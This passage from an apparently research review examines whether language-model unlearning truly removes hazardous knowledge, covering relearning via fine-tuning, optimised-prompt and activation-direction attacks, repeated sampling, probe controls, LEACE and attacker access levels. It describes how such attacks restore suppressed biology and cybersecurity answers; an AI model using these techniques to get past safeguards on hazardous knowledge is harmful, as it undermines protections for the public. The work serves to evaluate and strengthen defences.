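Xiao and colleagues propose a reason why recovery is so easy. They took the activations that the original model computes on forget-set text and found the directions in which these vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions. Retraining then reverses the changes, often by more than 90%, while changes along the minor directions last longer. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that retraining undoes is approximately

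$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the amount of retraining and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula depends on a linear approximation, but it would explain why practising on T helps with V: the two groups share the dominant directions.

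A method that acts on the minor directions should then be harder to reverse. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, combining their method with two other recent techniques limited cybersecurity accuracy to 31.6% after retraining. They report that the benefit carried over to Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

Two other papers tested relearning on *TOFU*. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 model rapidly recovers knowledge unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining the model without the forget set. In *BLADE* (2026), which tested models with one and three billion weights, relearning also weakened the unlearning achieved by both the new method and a competing one called PDU.

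Both papers fine-tuned on the forget set itself, so a rising score could reflect new learning. The comparison with a retrained model in *De-attribute to Forget* is more informative because the retrained model has to learn the facts for the first time. If an unlearned model learns them faster, it probably still had some of them.

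## Does successful recovery prove that the knowledge was still there?

An attack that adds information to a model, through fine-tuning or an optimised prompt, may teach the knowledge it appears to uncover. This is the strongest objection to the fine-tuning results, and information theory gives it an exact form. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $D$ everything the attacker brings, such as fine-tuning text or an optimised prompt. Then

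$$I(Y; U(\theta), D) = I(Y; D) + I(Y; U(\theta) \mid D)$$

The left side is how much the weights and the attacker's data together reveal about the answer. $I(Y; D)$ is how much the data reveal alone, and $I(Y; U(\theta) \mid D)$ is how much the weights add for someone who already has the data. Unlearning can lower only the last term, because the developer doesn't control what data an attacker has.

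If $D$ states the answer outright, the last term is zero for every model, including the original. Deeb and Roger's condition for removal, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, doesn't quite guarantee that the last term is zero. If the weights held an encrypted answer and $D$ held the key, neither would reveal the answer alone, but together they would.

### Fine-tuning a model that had nothing to remember

Feng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can produce apparent recovery in a model with no hidden knowledge. They created ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in *TOFU*, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions. Phi-1.5 is a small model that came out before *TOFU*, so it couldn't have already learned about the authors. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly.

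The researchers attribute the rise to spurious correlations in *TOFU* that let a model generalise from some authors to others, but they don't report whether all ten questions about an author stayed on the same side of the split. If they drew 500 questions at random, roughly 94% of the authors would have at least one question in the training set. Practice with the format may also have helped, since a small model can be bad at answering with a letter until it has seen examples. Whatever the cause, the score rose in a model that had no knowledge of the authors to recover.

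*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) provides separate evidence that *TOFU* answers are easy to guess. Yang and Yeung took a model trained on *TOFU* without the forget-set authors and measured its loss on the answers about those authors. The loss was about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on new questions about facts that no model had been taught. They conclude that a model can infer much of the forget set from the style of the rest. But some answers are harder to guess, since the never-exposed model in Hu and colleagues' relearning test named none of the missing book titles.

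The format of the fine-tuning data also affected recovery. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned multiple-choice biology questions with NPO and another that had unlearned biology papers with RMU, then fine-tuned each on retain-set material in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An attacker who knows how the developer did the unlearning therefore has an advantage, and an attack that recovers little may only mean that the tester picked the wrong format.

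The scoring method mattered even more. A tester can take the most probable answer letter or compare the probabilities of the four answer texts. Fine-tuning tended to return letter scores to their original level, but text scores didn't recover in the same way, especially for NPO. Łucki and colleagues' prompt attack on the RMU model showed a similar gap, with 53.9% on letters but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself.

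The gap casts doubt on whether the attacker gained usable knowledge, as in Hu and colleagues' free-text tests, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack taught the model anything. A model that picks the right letter for more than half of 1,273 questions has information about the answers, wherever that information came from.

### Could a short prompt contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues argue that the prompt itself might have supplied the answers. The attack places the same 100 tokens before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a string of this length can carry

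$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Picking one of four options takes two bits. For 55% of about 1,300 questions, this comes to

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The prompt therefore has enough room for the answers. It would need less than this, because the model would guess some answers correctly by chance. A prompt could encode the answers to 520 questions in 1,040 bits, leave the model to guess the other 780, and still reach 55% accuracy.

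But the prompt could have had room for the answers without containing them. Łucki and colleagues fitted the prompt to fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Any information it held about the other answers, nearly 1,300 of them, must have come from one of the two models used in the search. Answers from the unlearned model's weights would be the hidden knowledge that the attack was meant to find. The search also used the original model, favouring prompts that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's. But it compared activations only on the few fitting questions, and those activations are unlikely to encode the answers to a thousand others.

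The unlearned model would also have to decode a list of answers from a string of nonsense and match each one to the right question, without any training to do so. A simpler explanation is that the prompt stops RMU from disrupting the early layers.

To support their argument, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prompt on this model using seven of the questions. Adding the prompt before the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt could have leaked answers, because it was optimised on a model that had memorised them, but it may just have made the ordinary model better at multiple-choice questions. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised a model's score from 70% to 75% even though the model had never undergone unlearning. Optimising a prompt on the ordinary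 model in the same way would help to distinguish these explanations, but Feng and colleagues report no such test. Their argument shows that prompt attacks need a control, but I see no strong reason to think that the prompt used on the RMU model taught it the answers.

They propose two principles for future tests. Under *minimal information injection*, a test should add as little information as possible to the model it examines. Under *downstream task awareness*, it should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended questions. In practice, they want researchers to state an "injection budget" for each attack and to report leakage across several formats.

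They also recommend tests of memorisation, which look for the shortest string that makes a model write a given text. For the first 100 WMDP biology questions, the median answer was 2.5 times as long as the string needed to produce it in the original Zephyr-7B, 1.25 times after RMU and 1.58 times after NPO. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model supplied part of the answer but doesn't prove it. An optimised token can carry 15 bits, far more than a token of ordinary English usually does, so a short string could still hold a longer answer.

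### The same dispute about probes

Researchers who probe language models for grammar had already faced this problem. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs with high accuracy may be reading the grammar from the activations, or it may have learned the labels itself during training. To distinguish the two, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The paper defines *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

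| Probe on ELMo, an early language model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Although the three probes are similarly accurate on the real labels, the large nonlinear probe is almost as accurate on random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model represents grammar. The same concern applies to Reisizadeh and colleagues' large decoders.

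Other researchers dispute how to build the control. Pimentel and colleagues object that giving each word one fixed label makes the control unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. They prefer *control functions*, which change the representation instead of the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels using the representation, and this measure also reflects how hard the labels are to learn. Measuring how quickly an unlearned model relearns is based on a similar idea.

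The control also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations at different steps of a model's reasoning, where the step alone helps predict the label. One of its controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same step. In the demographic work, Barrett and colleagues dealt with a similar shortcut by testing their probes on people who were not in the training data.

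### Ruling out new learning

A tester can choose training facts that reveal nothing about the test facts, as Deeb and Roger did when they split theirs into T and V. This makes $I(Y; D)$ close to zero by design. They state that training on T should not raise accuracy on V in a model that has seen neither. A dataset can easily break this condition, as their first set of birthdays did because it contained duplicated names. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also gave an attacker part of the forget set, and reports that the attack recovered little beyond that part. Without the held-back facts, the attack could have looked successful.

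Another option is to use training data that contain almost no relevant information. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with three sets of such data, graded by relevance. For WMDP, the most relevant set gives background on the subjects of the questions, the next covers college biology, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. If training on Lorem Ipsum restored a model's knowledge of viruses, the text could not have been the source of that knowledge. A failure to restore it would be only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, since text with no relevant information may also do little to reverse the unlearning.

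The most general remedy is to run the same attack on a never-exposed model. Its score after the attack includes what it learned from the attacker's data and what it can work out by combining those data with general knowledge. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. All three models answer four-option questions.

| Invented example | Before the attack | After the attack | Gain |
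|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Unlearned model | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Never-exposed model | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The attack raised the unlearned model's score by 30 points, out of the 40 that unlearning had removed. It also raised the never-exposed model's score by 15 points (last row), although that model had nothing to recover. A gain of that size accounts for half of the apparent recovery.

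The remaining 15 points do not measure exactly what the weights kept, because the attack may have taught some answers that the unlearned model still had. Suppose each model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and the data teach both models the same answers. A model that scores 40% then knows 20% of the answers, and one that scores 55% knows 40%. The unlearned model must therefore have kept between 20% and 40% of the answers.

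*UNO* (2025) used this control on image generators. It applied the same attack, 50 steps of fine-tuning with 20 examples, to unlearned models and to a model retrained without the forgotten images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, so the attack had found something that unlearning did not remove. The results differed sharply between datasets, and each came from a single run.

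A single never-exposed model may not be an adequate control. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to language models with between 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, and trained matching models on the same material without the forget set. When they repeated this training, the loss on one fact in ten changed by more than 0.8 in the model family that varied least, and by more than 2.9 in the one that varied most. A small difference between an unlearned model and a single control could therefore be noise.

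The wording of the questions also matters. Yang and Yeung looked at unlearned models that closely matched the never-exposed one on wordings used in training. On new wordings, these models' loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 lower than the level for facts they had never learned, so they had kept some of the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also argues for comparing unlearned models with a retrained model, on internal representations as well as outputs.

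For WMDP, a true control would require pretraining a model without the hazardous knowledge. Yang and Yeung offer a test that needs less compute. It compares the forgotten facts with invented facts of the same kind that the model never saw. If the forgotten facts are easier for the model, it has probably kept something. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test rejected every model that had not been through unlearning and accepted 44 of those never exposed to the facts. It fails on *TOFU*, where the forgotten answers are easy even for a model that never saw them. For hazardous biology, questions based on papers published after a model's training might serve the same purpose as the invented facts.

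### Are the recovered answers genuine?

A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 examined what models write after an attack. It used six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. One attack was fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. This raised the RMU version's biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell slightly, from 62.5% to 59.2%. Maths problems can't teach virology, so the recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. It contrasts with the finding in *Beyond Forgetting* that unrelated samples did not restore knowledge.

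The gradient difference version is harder to interpret. The maths training raised its biology score from 26.4% to 54.1%, but also raised its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%. The training had restored general ability to a badly damaged model, and that ability is enough to answer some of the biology questions without any hazardous knowledge.

Another attack removed a single direction from the activations, calculated from the average difference between the original and unlearned models on forget-set prompts. It raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, and that of a variant, ILU-RMU, from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then had the models write out their reasoning on questions where the attack had changed the answer, and counted an answer as genuine if the reasoning supported the correct option.

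| Answers | Genuine | Correct option, but the text does not support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed by the attack | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, changed by the attack | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. But only 60% to 63% of the answers that were correct throughout counted as genuine, so much of the incoherence comes from the unlearned models rather than the attack. Lucky guesses explain some of the rest. If a model scores 53.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the others, about 29% of its correct answers are guesses.

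The samples were small, and all the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 answers. At that size, the true figure behind the 40% could be between about 23% and 59%, and chance could explain the gaps between changed and unchanged answers. The study also covers only one base model and, in this part, only two of the six unlearned versions. The results support Feng and colleagues' warning that letter scores overstate usable knowledge. They give no sign that the attack taught the models anything, since removing one direction could hardly supply hundreds of separate answers.

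### Asking the same question many times

An attacker can also leave the model and the prompt alone and simply ask again. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so an answer that is unlikely on the first attempt may turn up on the fiftieth. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this with the expected score of the best of $k$ answers:

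$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of answer $j$, which on *TOFU* is 1 if the answer implies the true one and 0 otherwise. No training takes place, so the attack can't teach the model anything. They included a never-exposed model among those they tested on *TOFU*:

| Model | One answer | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
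| Never exposed | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |

A model that had never seen the authors scored 0.622, so only the excess over that score can be evidence of remaining knowledge. NPO scored 0.745, an excess of 0.123, which is a little under half of the original model's excess of 0.264. BLUR-NPO scored 0.552, below the never-exposed model, so by this measure its score is no evidence of remaining knowledge.

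An example from MUSE-News shows how a model can answer correctly without the knowledge. The correct answer to one question is 669, the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The never-exposed model produced nonsense when it always chose the most likely token, but one of its 64 randomly sampled answers was 669.

The information in this case comes from the scoring, because whoever picks the best of 128 answers already knows the correct one. That choice can add up to $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits. A real attacker would have to work out which of the 128 answers to believe. The problem is worst for multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing at random will pick the right letter at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. On WMDP, the RMU model's multiple-choice score rose with the number of attempts, but this alone doesn't distinguish knowledge from guessing. Its written answers also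 leaked more when sampling was more random, which is better evidence of knowledge, though there was no comparison with a model that had never been exposed to the material.

Training a model with the correct answers can teach it those answers, so later success doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. In another forum experiment from 2026, a researcher rewarded an unlearned Llama-2-7B for sampled answers that resembled the correct ones. Its first-attempt success rate rose from about 5% to 60%. The training may have recovered retained knowledge, but the reward also provided information about the correct answers, and a model never exposed to the material could have learned from it too.

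A low score after repeated sampling does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that 64 attempts recovered at most 0.25% of the cybersecurity answers from two models. The method detects the forbidden topic and intervenes while the model is running, so the result shows that the intervention is hard to get past by asking again, but is not evidence about what the weights contain.

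Yang and Yeung deliberately built an even simpler case. They took models that still had all their knowledge and subtracted 10 from the output scores of the tokens in the answers the models were supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that only involved running it. They note that such a model relearns the answers instantly, so a tester who avoids fine-tuning for fear of teaching the model the answers would miss that it still had them.

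## What changes when the target is a capability and not a labelled attribute?

All of these tests need a list of what the model should have forgotten. For a demographic attribute, that list is a column of labels. The race labels in the 2018 experiment gave the researchers a precise target. The encoder hides race if nobody can predict the label from its activations. The labels also set a chance level and let the researchers balance the test set. With labels, a researcher can sometimes prove that a whole class of probes must fail.

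### What LEACE can prove

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when this happens for linear probes. Let $h$ be the activation vector and $z$ the label. Linear probes fail if the average activation vector is the same in every group $i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = i] = \mathbb{E}[h]$$

Here, "fail" means that for every convex loss, including the one usually used to train classifiers, the probe's average loss is no lower than that of a constant guess, which makes the same prediction for everyone. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess, the group averages must be equal.

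The proof uses two facts. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output on the group's average vector. And with a convex loss, the probe's average loss on a group is at least the loss at its average output. So the probe does no better on the real data than on a copy in which everyone has their group's average vector. If the groups share one average, everyone in the copy has the same vector, and the probe can't tell the groups apart.

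The LEACE method makes the groups' average activations equal. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the label, and then reverses the rescaling. Of all edits of this simple type that make the averages equal, it changes the activations least. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction when there are two groups.

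The guarantee is narrow. In the earlier two-number example, both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, and multiplying the numbers would still reveal everyone's gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Suppose women always score 0, while men score +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The averages are equal, but a man ranks below a woman three times out of four. Belrose and colleagues themselves conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

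LEACE needs a label for every example it uses to estimate the averages, but not for new inputs. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from language models, they used a tagging program to label about four million tokens for each model family.

### A capability has no agreed boundary

A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to help with weapons has no equivalent of the tagging program. Someone could label passages as hazardous or harmless and run LEACE with those labels, but the edit would only stop linear probes from detecting which kind of passage the model is reading. It wouldn't target what the model knows about the subject. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between erasing attributes from activations and erasing knowledge of a concept from the weights, which is its aim.

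The PISCES paper works with concepts such as Harry Potter and guns, and concedes that a concept is hard to define precisely. Its method splits weight vectors into simpler components and searches for those associated with words about the concept. The researchers then filter the results by hand, so they partly decide what counts as part of the concept.

The contents of the WMDP forget text also depend on the researchers' choices. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub with a list of keywords, then kept the passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. A different list, rater or threshold would have given a different target. The race labels in the tweet experiment contained errors too, but a researcher could in principle check them by asking the writers, which isn't possible for the language model's ratings.

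A capability also includes skills. In the first version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were about reviewing low-level code or program functions, or dissecting network traffic. A model can answer many such questions by reading the code in the question, without remembering any document about hacking. Removing that ability would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

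Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their retraining test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. The test requires training facts that reveal nothing about the test facts, and they see no easy way to split a skill like that. A model that practises on half of a set of programming exercises should get better at the other half, whether or not it already had a hidden ability. The high recovery rates are therefore strong evidence about facts, but applying them to skills requires a further inference.

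Chance is also a less useful baseline when the target is a capability. A model may score above 25% on WMDP using only permitted knowledge, because ordinary biology is enough to rule out some of the wrong options. The right comparison would be the score of a version of Zephyr-7B that knew general biology well but had never been exposed to the hazardous material, and nobody knows that score.

Developers can list what a model should keep instead of listing everything hazardous. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) have the model generate varied text, then train it on that text to give every possible next token about the same probability, while also training it on medical instructions. They then replace any near-uniform output with a fixed refusal. On a Llama model with one billion weights, jailbreaks succeeded about half the time before unlearning. They succeeded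 21% to 23% of the time after conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, with the same medical training and refusal rule, and at most 0.3% of the time after exclusive unlearning. With exclusive unlearning, the model's average score on medical multiple-choice tests fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%.

Sasaki and colleagues note that this approach is less suitable for a general-purpose model, because the developer must define the abilities to keep. It also doesn't settle what to do with hazardous knowledge that is needed in medicine.

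### When useful and harmful knowledge overlap

CUT, the earlier method from the first version of the WMDP paper, also caused large losses in virology and computer security, as RMU did. It barely changed Zephyr-7B's college biology score, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but lowered its virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%. On the larger Yi-34B, the computer security score fell from 84% to 46%.

Part of this damage may come from the method. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain set, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. As a result, the model got little training on the harmless material closest to the hazards. When they used CUT to remove three ordinary subjects from Zephyr-7B, the damage to neighbouring subjects varied widely.

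| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Neighbouring subject to keep | Score on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8%, then 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6%, then 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2%, then 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6%, then 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7%, then 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3%, then 32.4% |

A more precise method can reduce the damage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared several methods on a Gemma model with two billion weights. On subjects similar to the erased concept, the model kept 84% of its original accuracy after PISCES, 77% after RMU and 54% after ELM. But a children's book series is easier to separate from related subjects than weapons research is from virology.

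The problem is hard to see in many benchmarks because their forget and retain questions are so different. Hu and colleagues, whose BLUR benchmark also supplied the graded relearning texts, offer a question that fits both sets, whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The toxin in Botox is both a medicine and a potential biological weapon, so it is unclear how a well-unlearned model should answer.

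They also tested cruder mixtures. When a prompt combined a forget question with an unrelated harmless one, unlearned models gave significantly less of the harmless answer than when asked the harmless question alone. In another test, they replaced some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions on ordinary subjects with terms common in the forget text. One algebra question, for example, listed "Mpro", a term from the biology papers, alongside three numbers. The right answer hadn't changed, but some unlearned models now answered at random or incorrectly. These models appear to have learned to react to vocabulary, which is a poor guide to whether a request is dangerous.

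Demographic attributes can overlap with the main task too. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of the gap in how well the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap measure also rose, to 0.158. Some of the information that helped predict professions also contributed to the gap between men and women.

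Labels at least make this overlap possible to study. Each biography has both a gender and a profession, so a researcher can compare male and female nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses this idea to remove an attribute separately within each group of the main task. But the same fact about how a virus spreads can serve vaccine or weapons work, depending on what the reader does with it, so a researcher has no separate versions to compare.

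### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Even perfect removal might not stop a model from using forbidden knowledge. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that language models can learn from their prompts. A user can therefore supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without changing any weights.

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger but wants to keep cats and zebras. The model still needs to know what "big" and "striped" mean, because it uses both to recognise a zebra. A user can then define an unfamiliar word as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" would prevent this but would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Similarly, a model that has never seen the word "bomb" may still know enough chemistry to work out what a user is describing.

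Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ a set of forbidden questions. The claim is that for some prompt

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Shumailov and colleagues argue that this applies even to exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the forbidden data. If they are right, matching a never-exposed model is a sound test of removal but not of safety, because the never-exposed model could respond to the same prompt in the same way. They conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer, though they expect these filters to have limits too.

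Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how much information the user has to supply. Someone who can write out every missing fact already has those facts, so the model adds little beyond convenience. The risk is greater when a user can paste in a technical paper without understanding it, or when the model can infer the rest from a few definitions. A user who couldn't have reached the conclusion alone still gains from it, even though the prompt and the model's general knowledge already implied it.

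This makes the two problems more alike, because the unwanted information now arrives with the input, as it does in a tweet. Fairness researchers could try to discard information about the writer's race, since a model doesn't need it to judge a tweet's mood. But a general-purpose model can't discard what it reads about chemistry and still be useful to chemists.

### How much danger does a restored score represent?

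Suppose a project has five necessary steps, and a model has probability $p$ of giving correct help with each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of correct help with all five is $p^5$. This is 59% when $p = 0.9$ and 8% when $p = 0.6$, so reducing $p$ by a third removes most of the chance of correct help with the whole project.

However, much depends on whether the steps succeed or fail independently. A user who notices a wrong answer can ask again, and a model that answers correctly on one step may well do so on the others. The table shows the outcome of the same five-step project under different assumptions.

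| Recall per step | Independent steps, one try | Independent steps, two tries each | Steps all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 42% | 60% |

The two-try column assumes that the user always recognises a mistake and that the second answer is independent of the first. A partial loss of knowledge could therefore be a strong defence against a novice who can't tell which answers are wrong, but a weak one against an expert.

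Restoring a benchmark score also restores no more knowledge than the original model had. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about 64% on the WMDP biology questions. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 52% of the answers. At that rate, it would know all five of five randomly drawn, independent facts about 4% of the time. An attack that fully restores this model proves that unlearning failed to remove the knowledge, but the restored model may still not be dangerous. The same attack would matter more on a much more capable model.

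Li and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only when someone attempts a whole task. The questions don't test whether a model would give useful help at the right moment, and the paper warns that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning. Li and colleagues also address the objection that the real bottleneck is equipment and materials, replying that automation and outsourced laboratory work may remove it and that some knowledge helps people get around it.

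To find out whether a model's knowledge helps people in practice, researchers have to test people. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial of whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices. The trial found no statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, but the interval around the estimate was too wide to rule out a benefit large enough to matter. Later models may also help more.

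The trial did not test unlearning, but it is relevant to interpreting unlearning attacks because a model can contain a lot of biological knowledge without measurably improving a novice's laboratory work. A restored WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that the model is dangerous again, just as a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the developer has prevented harm.

### Some facts may still be worth removing

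Removing hazardous knowledge may still be worth trying. Li and colleagues argue that some biological knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mainly offensive. They think a model could lose it without much effect on general biology or the development of countermeasures. They are less hopeful about cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves both attack and defence. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. These judgements are about the subjects rather than the unlearning methods. The damage that CUT did to virology shows that a method can fail to separate hazardous from benign knowledge even where experts see a distinction.

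The five-step example supports their argument. If recall stays at 0.9 for four steps but falls to 0.1 for the fifth, the chance of getting all five right drops from 59% to about 7%. The developer doesn't have to remove a whole field if one necessary fact is hard to replace. The best facts to remove are those a model can't work out from permitted knowledge, just as nobody can deduce the year an organisation was founded. They should also be hard to find elsewhere, since an attacker who finds one can paste it into the prompt.

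Facts of this kind are also the unlearning target most like a labelled attribute. A developer can list them and write questions with a meaningful chance level. A tester can fine-tune the model on some of them and check whether the others return, as Deeb and Roger did. The demographic evidence therefore applies more directly to a claim that a model has lost listed facts than to a claim that it can no longer help build a weapon.

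## What changes when the attacker can rewrite the weights?

In Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 tweet experiment, the attacker was trained only on finished vectors and race labels, with no access to the encoder or the tweets. With the tweets, it wouldn't have needed the vectors. A network they trained to predict race directly from the text was 83.9% accurate, compared with 56.0% for the attacker trained only on the cleaned vectors.

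Attackers range from users who see only a language model's answers to users who have a full copy of its weights. The value of an unlearning claim depends on which attackers it covers.

### Four levels of access

| What the attacker can do | What suppression gives | What removal adds | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| See answers only | Stops casual questions, but a clever prompt may get through | A clever prompt can release only what the user types in or the model can infer | Strong prompt attacks and repeated sampling |
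| Fine-tune through a provider | Little, since harmless training data can undo it | The customer must upload the missing knowledge, and the provider can look for it | Fine-tuning on data the provider would accept |
| Read or alter activations | Little, if a layer still computes the answer or an intervention can restore it | The activations can't reveal an answer that is in neither the weights nor the prompt | Fresh probes and interventions on the activations |
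| Download the weights | A short delay | The attacker must find suitable text and pay for the training | The cost of the best fine-tuning attack, compared with a never-exposed model |

Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is enough against casual users who can only send prompts, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. For hazardous knowledge, they conclude that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence. They also describe an intermediate attacker who knows the model's architecture or the unlearning method, and they list relearning among the techniques this attacker might use. But knowing these details doesn't let an attacker change the weights, so the table treats fine-tuning access separately.

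The difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters a great deal when a provider lets customers fine-tune its model. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text restored suppressed knowledge, and in one experiment so did fine-tuning on school maths problems. A provider who screened such data for dangerous content would find nothing to reject. If the knowledge has been removed, the customer has to upload text that contains it, which the provider could detect. Running the unlearning step after the customer's fine-tuning, as in Li and colleagues' setting, avoids the problem.

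Outsiders who can read a model's activations usually also have its weights, but they may not need to change them. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple linear probes could extract potentially dangerous signals from biological models, and that filtering the training data was not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

### Why the claim has to be about cost

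Anyone who has downloaded a model can change every number in it. With enough suitable text, they can teach it a removed subject much as the original developer did. At worst, they can throw the unlearned weights away and start with something else. For someone who wants a capable model with the hazardous knowledge, the cost of getting one after an unlearned model's release therefore satisfies

$$C_{unlearned} \le \min(C_{scratch}, C_{other})$$

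where $C_{scratch}$ is the cost of training a new model and $C_{other}$ is the cost of teaching the same material to another available model of similar ability. Even perfect unlearning can't push the attacker's cost above the cheapest alternative.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, state that no known method can definitively prevent people from training open weights. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo the slowdown from a broad class of defences that only slow training, with an overhead that grows linearly with model size.

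A model that was never trained on the material can be taught it cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on protein sequences, leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, this took the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training, and cost $47 to $79. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had researchers on the team, described the filtering in October 2026 as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

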